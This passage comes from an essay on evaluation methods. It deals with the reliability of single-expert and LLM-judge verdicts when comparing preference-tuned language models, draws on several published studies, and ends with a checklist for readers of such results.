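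The both-fail verdicts, by contrast, ranged from 1 prompt in 150 to 44 in 150. If the experts had applied the same standard, chance would produce a spread this wide in fewer than one in a billion studies. All three read the same answers under the same written guidelines, which reserved "both fail" for serious faults, but Expert 1 evidently had a much stricter idea of what counts as a serious fault. A developer who asked only Expert 2 whether the models were good enough to release would have heard almost nothing about failures.

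An expert's threshold for failing an answer can also shift. Expert 2 compared the Baseline with SFT+DPO on 49 of Team 3's 50 prompts and marked 12 of them "both fail". When the same expert compared SFT-Only with SFT+DPO on all 50, SFT-Only won five times and the expert never chose "both fail". If SFT+DPO's answers were the same in both comparisons, at least seven that failed against the Baseline tied or won against SFT-Only. The guidelines allowed a tie only when both answers were of high quality.

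These shifts make another result harder to interpret. SFT-Only beat the Baseline in 51.3% of all judgments, while SFT+DPO beat it in only 45.8%. Sencar and colleagues suggest that the curated pairs may have introduced failures on some prompts, because two of the experts often gave "both fail" to SFT+DPO and the Baseline on prompts that SFT-Only had handled well. Changes in the experts' thresholds could have produced some of this pattern. In decisive judgments, both models beat the Baseline 78% of the time.

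The experts may also have had different tastes on particular topics. On Team 3's 50 prompts, Expert 2 preferred SFT+DPO to SFT-Only by 23 to 5, while Expert 1 preferred SFT-Only by 8 to 5. Chance would rarely produce such a contrast in a comparison chosen in advance, but this is the most striking of several possible comparisons. It is a reason to look at those prompts again, but it doesn't establish that the experts' tastes differed.

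### A difference that all three experts saw

The experts were much more consistent about the curated example answers. Each of them preferred SFT-Only to the Baseline by a wide margin:

| | SFT-Only wins | Baseline wins | SFT-Only's share of decisive judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 53 | 11 | 83% |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 21 | 81% |
| Expert 3 | 91 | 33 | 73% |

Expert 3's interval is the lowest of the three and still starts at about 65%, so any one of these experts would have led a reader to the same conclusion about which model was better. SFT+DPO also beat the Baseline with all three experts, winning 75% to 84% of decisive judgments. But agreement on individual prompts was low, with a kappa of 0.183 for SFT-Only against the Baseline.

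The three experts could still share a bias, most obviously toward longer answers. SFT-Only's answers averaged 340 words, about 2.2 times the Baseline's 152, although the paper's text reports a ratio of 2.7. SFT-Only's answer was longer on 79% of the prompts, and it won more often as the difference in length grew, with a correlation of 0.355.

Sencar and colleagues point out that some of the extra length was intended. The framework calls for context and a fair account of scholarly disagreement, which take space, and the experts had instructions to reward completeness. Sencar and colleagues accept that their data can't separate the effect of this added content from a simple preference for longer answers. In *JudgmentBench*, reversing the difference in length moved the attorneys' win rate by 27 points, or about 13 in each direction, so a lead of 23 points or more over an even split would be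 large for length alone. But results from lawyers judging contracts may not apply to scholars judging ethics.

Answer length could account for some of SFT+DPO's small lead over SFT-Only. The median answer was 289 words for SFT+DPO and 260 for SFT-Only, so SFT+DPO may have had the longer answer in most pairs. Sencar and colleagues conclude that length doesn't explain the difference, and the averages are close, at 335 words for SFT+DPO and 340 for SFT-Only. But the averages are misleading, because a few of SFT-Only's answers were extremely long, up to 2,188 words.

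### Experts who judged their own prompts

The three experts had led the teams that wrote the training data, and each judged 50 prompts of their own. Sencar and colleagues checked for favoritism by comparing each expert's verdicts on their own prompts with those on everyone else's. Across all three comparisons, Expert 1 gave wins to the curated models on 50.0% of their own prompts and 20.7% of the others. The figures were 45.0% and 61.9% for Expert 2, and 47.3% and 65.3% for Expert 3. Since only one expert seemed to favor the curated models on their own prompts, the researchers found no consistent bias.

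This check confuses the expert with the prompts. Every expert strongly preferred SFT-Only to the Baseline on Team 1's prompts, so Expert 1 would have shown the same pattern without any favoritism. The measure also counts a win for either curated model, so in the comparison between SFT-Only and SFT+DPO every decisive verdict counts as a win. A fairer check is to see how different experts judged the same prompts. This table gives SFT-Only's share of decisive judgments against the Baseline, with each expert's own prompts in bold:

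| Prompts written by | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | **97%** | 94% | 87% |
| Expert 2 | 64% | **71%** | 53% |
| Expert 3 | 71% | 67% | **76%** |

Each expert favored SFT-Only on their own prompts slightly more than either colleague did, but Expert 1's percentages on the other two experts' prompts each come from fewer than 20 verdicts. The pattern disappears when the opponent is SFT+DPO, where Expert 2 favored SFT-Only less than either colleague did on Expert 2's prompts. This is weak evidence of favoritism, but the published analysis could easily have missed any favoritism.

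Leaving out each expert's own prompts doesn't change the direction of the result. SFT-Only still beat the Baseline in 68% of Expert 1's decisive judgments, 84% of Expert 2's and 72% of Expert 3's. Expert 1's figure now comes from only 31 decisive judgments, split 21 to 10, so a study that used only that expert and excluded their own prompts would have been inconclusive.

Neither check can detect a bias that all three experts share. They designed the framework, supervised the training data and then judged how well the models followed the framework. They are well qualified to judge whether the data made the model follow this framework, which is what the study tested. An outside scholar who knew the framework but had not helped write the data would have made the result more convincing. The verdicts also don't show what Muslim users in general would prefer, and the researchers don't claim that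 they do.

### When one expert would have been enough

Specialist A preferred the supervised infertility model 77.5% of the time, which is about as strong as the 73% to 83% preferences for SFT-Only over the Baseline. Two other experts in the Qatar study reached the same conclusion, but the only other specialist in the infertility study was close to evenly split. A reader who saw only one expert's win rate could not have told these situations apart.

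The answers give a better clue. The Baseline's were less than half as long as SFT-Only's on average, and the experts shared a detailed framework that required context short answers tend to leave out. The infertility models were almost equally accurate, and nothing in the study suggests that the specialists chose between them by checking the details. Their feasibility ratings hardly depended on whether the dose, regimen or treatment matched the record. Liu and colleagues infer that the specialists were judging how coherent the whole plan seemed, which careful doctors can easily disagree about.

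An earlier experiment by the same group may be a middle case. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, asked two reproductive physicians to rate reasoning that a model had written for 200 infertility cases. Adding six carefully chosen examples to the prompt raised the average scores by 0.33 to 0.38 points on three criteria, about three times the largest difference between the supervised and GRPO models. The physicians had first scored ten cases together and discussed their differences. Their ratings were within one point of each other on at least 88% of answers, though that is weak evidence of agreement when most scores are 4 or 5. Because the difference was this large and the physicians had settled on a common standard, either of them would probably have found it alone, but the article gives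 no separate results for each physician to confirm this.

One expert would thus have been enough to show that the curated examples brought the Qatar model closer to its framework, as the framework's designers understood it. Testing whether GRPO had made the infertility model less convincing to specialists required more than one, because the answer depended on which specialist the researchers asked. The test of the curated preference pairs mainly lacked decisive judgments. At the observed win rate of 57%, a study needs roughly 400 of them for 80% power, and the three experts together supplied 220. Giving the same three experts more prompts would have helped with this, but it would not have settled how often the models' answers were unacceptable, since Expert 1 and Expert 2 would probably have kept applying different standards.

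## Working with a single expert, and reading a single-expert result

A team that can get only one expert can't measure how far experts differ, and using more prompts won't change that. But it can still find out whether its expert is consistent, reads attentively and gets the facts right. Suppose the expert has time for 300 verdicts. Here is one way to spend them:

| Type of pair | Number | Counts toward the win rate |
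|---|---|---|
| New comparisons of the two models | 250 | yes |
| Earlier pairs repeated in reversed order | 25 | no |
| Pairs with a known better answer | 25 | no |

Leaving 50 verdicts out of the win rate reduces its precision only slightly. At a win rate of 60%, the margin of error is 6.1 points with 250 decisive judgments and 5.5 points with 300.

### Before the first verdict

The expert first tries a draft rubric on ten or twenty practice pairs, and the team rewrites whatever was unclear. The team then writes down the main question, how to treat ties, how many judgments to collect, and what result would count as an improvement, and changes none of these afterwards.

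Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, followed a rule of this kind for a Tamil language model that they released in October 2026. Before the final version answered any of the 100 test prompts, they decided that it had to beat two earlier versions, each by at least 10 points and with a 95% interval above zero. An LLM judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the margin was the share of verdicts for the final version minus the share against it. The final version led one earlier version by 30 points (95% interval 14.5 to 45.0) and the other by 3 points (−12.5 to 18.5), so it failed the test, and they reported the failure. Without a fixed rule, they could have published only the 30-point lead.

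The expert should have had no part in training either model, which rules out anyone who wrote example answers, supplied preferences or chose which version to keep. In a very small field, the leading expert may already have done some of this. If so, it is usually better for that person to write the rubric and for a slightly less specialized outsider to judge the answers.

### During the judging

The team shows the expert about a tenth of the pairs again, at least a day later if possible, with the two answers in the opposite order. If the expert has to name a winner each time, a changed verdict means they picked the same side of the screen twice, so changed verdicts can reveal a habit of favoring one side. Suppose eight verdicts change. If the expert picked the left both times on four pairs and the right both times on the other four, they are probably wavering between close answers. If they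 picked the left both times on all eight, a habit of choosing the left is a better explanation, since wavering would put all eight on the same side less than 1% of the time.

An expert who repeats 21 of 25 verdicts has an intra-rater agreement of 84%, with an interval of 65% to 94%. That is enough to rule out random verdicts but too rough to support a precise correction to the win rate.

To make the pairs with a known better answer, the team copies a good answer and plants a fault in the copy that any competent expert should recognize, such as a tenfold dose or a missing warning about a drug interaction. Half of these answers should come from each model, so that neither model's style signals a fault. If the expert picks the sound answer in 24 of the 25 pairs, their true rate of doing so is probably between 80% and 99%. Picking it in only 15 would suggest that the expert is reading carelessly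 or that the questions lie outside their specialty. Spreading these pairs evenly through the sessions also helps reveal fatigue, which would make the misses cluster late in the day.

A high score on planted faults doesn't show that other experts would agree with the evaluator. Planted faults are usually easier to see than real ones, and they test knowledge and attention rather than taste. The two infertility specialists who differed by 23.5 points might both have scored 25 out of 25 at finding them.

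The expert should also write a sentence explaining each verdict before moving on. Readers would interpret the win rate differently if they knew that 90 of the tuned model's 150 wins were for tone and 20 for accuracy. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that reasons add information. In that study, 32 trained annotators gave 4,200 verdicts, then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud. Language models predicted an annotator's other verdicts slightly better when given the explanations as well as some past verdicts. Average accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5% on which answer was more harmless, and from 50.1% to 53.7% on which was more helpful. Records of clicks and reading times made the predictions worse on average, so they are probably not worth collecting for this purpose.

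He and colleagues acknowledge that people may partly rationalize a choice when they explain it afterwards. Explanations also take time, so if the expert can't explain every verdict, explaining a random fifth is better than explaining only the interesting ones.

### Checking the facts separately

The separate fact check can cover a random sample of both models' answers. It doesn't need an expert, since a student with a drug reference can look up a dose.

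The Tamil project shows why the win rate alone isn't enough. On the 100 test prompts, the LLM judge preferred the released model to the version from an earlier public trial on 52 prompts and the earlier version on 23. On a different set of 50 everyday prompts, the judge assessed whether each answer was usable on its own, and accepted 25 answers from the released model and 24 from the earlier one. Most of the rejected answers contained factual errors. For example, when a user asked for the two-bladed tool for cutting paper, the released model answered "knife". Kumaresan and colleagues suggest that the new training improved how the model answers more than what it knows, although the two tests used different prompts and scoring.

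### A second expert for 30 pairs

A colleague who can't judge the whole study may still agree to judge 30 pairs. The team should choose these pairs at random and hide the first expert's verdicts from the colleague. A colleague from another hospital or school of thought is more useful than one who trained alongside the first expert.

Here is how much the team can learn from 30 shared pairs if both experts must name a winner:

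| Pairs on which they agree | Observed agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 24 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 15 | 50% | 33% to 67% |

Perfect agreement would mean that the experts probably disagree on no more than about 11% of all pairs, and that their win rates differ by no more than that. Agreement on only 15 pairs may be no better than chance. In that case, the rubric would probably need rewriting, or the experts may want different things from an answer.

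The middle result is the most likely and the hardest to use. The two experts agree on 24 of the 30 shared pairs and disagree on six. If the first expert chose the tuned model in five of those six, its win rate on the shared pairs is 13 points higher with that expert than with the colleague, but a gap this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The difference would be significant (p = 0.03) only if the first expert chose the tuned model in all six, a gap of 20 points. Even if the two win rates are equal, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points. At this rate of agreement, detecting a true 10-point difference with 80% power would take about 155 shared pairs.

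The 30 pairs are still worth having, because a discussion of the six disputed ones may reveal a missed contraindication or a misread rubric.

### An LLM judge as the second opinion

An LLM judge can evaluate every pair for very little money, which makes it an appealing substitute for a colleague. The usual argument for using one is that its verdicts match people's about as often as people agree with one another.

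In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied what happens when a model learns preferences in one subject, such as engineering, and then answers questions in another, such as cooking. GPT-5-nano judged each model's answer against a human-written one. To validate this judge, three volunteers per subject judged 60 pairs. Leaving out ties, the judge agreed with individual volunteers on 62% to 78% of the engineering pairs and 62% to 80% of the cooking pairs. On average, the volunteers agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking.

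Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the judge's agreement with people falls within the human range. That is plausible, but they give only averages for the human pairs, and each percentage from 60 pairs has a margin of error of at least 10 points. The volunteers also didn't have to know anything about engineering or cooking, so the result doesn't show that the judge can stand in for a second expert.

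Further tests by the same researchers found what the judge had missed. When they told it to penalize engineering jargon in cooking answers, the win rate of a DPO model trained only on engineering data fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of a DPO model trained on artificial cooking preferences rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. In a separate test on news summaries, about 10% of the summaries from one kind of tuned model followed a stock template that began "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. Each summary read well on its own, so a judge that compared one pair at a time could not detect the repetition, but a person who read 250 of them probably would.

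Agreement was much lower when the people were medical experts. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) asked four experts to compare 246 pairs of summaries by Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, with ties allowed. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with one expert 50.54% of the time but with another only 36.65%. A team that hired only one of these experts would have formed a different opinion of GPT-4 as a judge depending on which one it hired.

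The experts seldom agreed with one another either, and all four gave the same verdict on only 19.2% of the pairs. To compare GPT-4 with an individual expert, Chen and colleagues left out one expert at a time and used the majority verdict of the other three as the reference. On average, the omitted expert matched the reference 45.10% of the time, and GPT-4 matched it 46.95% of the time. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the panel about as often as one of its own members did, but that is an easy standard to meet when the members agree so little.

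In the study, GPT-4 also agreed with at least one of the four experts on 83% of pairs. But given how often the experts agreed with each other, a judge that guessed at random would match at least one of them on roughly 60% to 76% of pairs. That rate is high because there were only three possible verdicts, and four experts will often cover two or all three of them.

GPT-4's verdicts were closer to those of lay people than to those of experts. On the three simpler sets of summaries, it agreed with the joint verdicts of two people without medical training 64% of the time, and with the experts' majority verdict 51% of the time. When GPT-4 and the lay readers chose a different summary from the experts, they often did so for its fluency or surface detail, while the experts cared more about clinical accuracy. Specialized training didn't fix this, since a model trained on biomedical text matched the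 expert panel only 38% of the time.

Similar overall win rates are also weak evidence that evaluators agree. Averaged over five sets of summaries, with ties excluded, Llama 2 won 65.9% of comparisons according to GPT-4 and 68.3% according to the experts. But the figures were 62% and 89% on one set, and 60% and 44% on another. These differences, some of which may be chance, largely canceled out in the average.

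### Why a judge can't replace the missing experts

He and colleagues tried to imitate individual evaluators with a language model. They gave it up to eight of an annotator's past verdicts, in some versions with the annotator's reasons, and asked it to predict new ones from three options, one of them neutral. In the setting they recommend, accuracy was 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same model without the examples. An annotator's own examples also worked better than other people's, so the model was using information specific to that annotator.

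Overall, the method did not significantly beat always predicting each person's most frequent verdict. When an annotator departed from the majority, which is what makes one evaluator different from another, the method predicted the verdict correctly 36% to 37% of the time. Random guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time.

Even a perfect imitation of the one available expert would repeat that expert's tastes, so it could not show how other experts would judge. To imitate a colleague, the team would first need the colleague's verdicts, and He and colleagues collected 100 from each annotator for each task. A team could also prompt a language model to play ten different physicians and calculate ten win rates. But the spread in those rates would depend on the prompts and on what the model has learned about how physicians differ, and the team would need a sample of real physicians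 to check whether it was realistic.

Running the same judge many times doesn't help either, because the results measure the judge's own inconsistency, not how much different speakers would disagree. In the Tamil project, the judge made four passes over the same 100 answers and rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable.

An LLM judge is more useful for finding pairs to recheck. It should see the same pairs as the expert, in both orders, since GPT-4's verdict depended on the order in about a quarter of the medical pairs. In *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model*, an expert reviewer compared the supervised model with the original, while an LLM judge compared the DPO model with the supervised one. The paper rightly doesn't report agreement between them, because they compared different pairs of models. Where expert and judge disagree on the same pair, a fact-checker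 can look for an error that one of them missed. The expert shouldn't revise any verdicts after this check, because reconsidering only the pairs on which the judge disagreed would pull the win rate toward the judge's.

### When one person is the whole population

Some models, like the senior engineer's drafting tool, have only one intended user. A novelist's writing assistant, for example, might learn from the novelist's own choices between drafts. Because only the novelist will use it, the ordinary confidence interval around its win rate, as judged by the novelist, doesn't need to account for other people's tastes.

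It is also fine that the novelist supplied the training preferences, because the model is supposed to learn that person's taste. The comparison should still be blind, and the test prompts should come from work done after the training. Tastes change, so the test is worth repeating after a few months.

A panel would be the wrong evaluator here. Annotators in the study by He and colleagues disagreed with the majority on 20% to 23% of pairs, so a panel could misjudge about one in five choices for a typical user. An imitation of the user would probably do worse, given the accuracy of current attempts.

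A developer who claims that a tuning method works for users in general needs results from more than one user. Each user should compare their own tuned model with the baseline, and the developer can then average the users' win rates.

### Reading a comparison on 30 prompts

The Tamil project also includes a small comparison by a single evaluator. All the fine-tuning was supervised, so the comparison does not test preference tuning, but readers can interpret the result in the same way. After an early round of fine-tuning, Kumaresan and colleagues had to choose between two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one from after a single pass through the training examples and one from after three. The first author, a native Tamil speaker, compared them blind on 30 prompts and preferred the later checkpoint on 17 and the earlier one on 8.

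The later checkpoint won 68% of the 25 decisive judgments, with an interval of 48% to 83% and a p-value of 0.11. If one of its losses had been a win, the split would have been 18 to 7 and the p-value 0.04, so one close call could have determined whether the result was statistically significant. If the true win rate is 68%, a study needs about 58 decisive judgments for 80% power, or about 70 prompts if the same share of pairs is undecided. That share also depends on the evaluator. Among ten annotators who did both tasks in He and colleagues' study, those who often chose the neutral option in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.73.

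The LLM judge's ratings slightly favored the earlier checkpoint, with 52 of 100 answers rated usable compared with 45 for the later one. This hardly contradicts the first author's verdicts, because the judge rated answers one at a time for usability, the difference was not significant, and the judge's totals could change by 11 points when it rated the same answers again.

Suppose the later checkpoint had been a preference-tuned model and the earlier one its supervised baseline. A careless summary would be that native speakers prefer the tuned model 68% of the time. The design supports a much weaker claim:

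One native speaker, who led the project, compared the models blind on 30 prompts and preferred the tuned model on 17 and the baseline on 8. The difference may be due to chance, and the study does not show what other speakers would prefer.

With 170 wins and 80 losses on independent prompts, the interval would narrow to about 62% to 73%. The team could then drop the warning about chance and say that this speaker prefers the tuned model, but it would still need the warning about other speakers.

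Kumaresan and colleagues don't overstate their result. They used it to decide which checkpoint to train further. A lead of 17 to 8 is a reasonable basis for that choice, since they had to continue from one of the checkpoints and had no strong evidence for the other. They also list the lack of human evaluation of the released model among its limitations.

### A checklist for readers

- Who gave the verdicts, and did that person help train either model or choose between versions?
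- Was the opponent really the supervised model from before preference tuning?
- Did the team fix the main question, the treatment of ties and the number of judgments in advance?
- How many wins, losses, ties and "both fail" verdicts were there, and on how many independent prompts?
- How often did the expert repeat a verdict on a reversed pair, and how often did they pick the known better answer?
- Did someone else check the facts, and how often was the winning answer also the longer one?
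- If an LLM judge gave a second opinion, did it see the same pairs in both orders, and how well does it agree with experts in this field?
- Does the conclusion describe one expert's preference or a whole profession's? If it describes a profession's, which other experts' verdicts support it?
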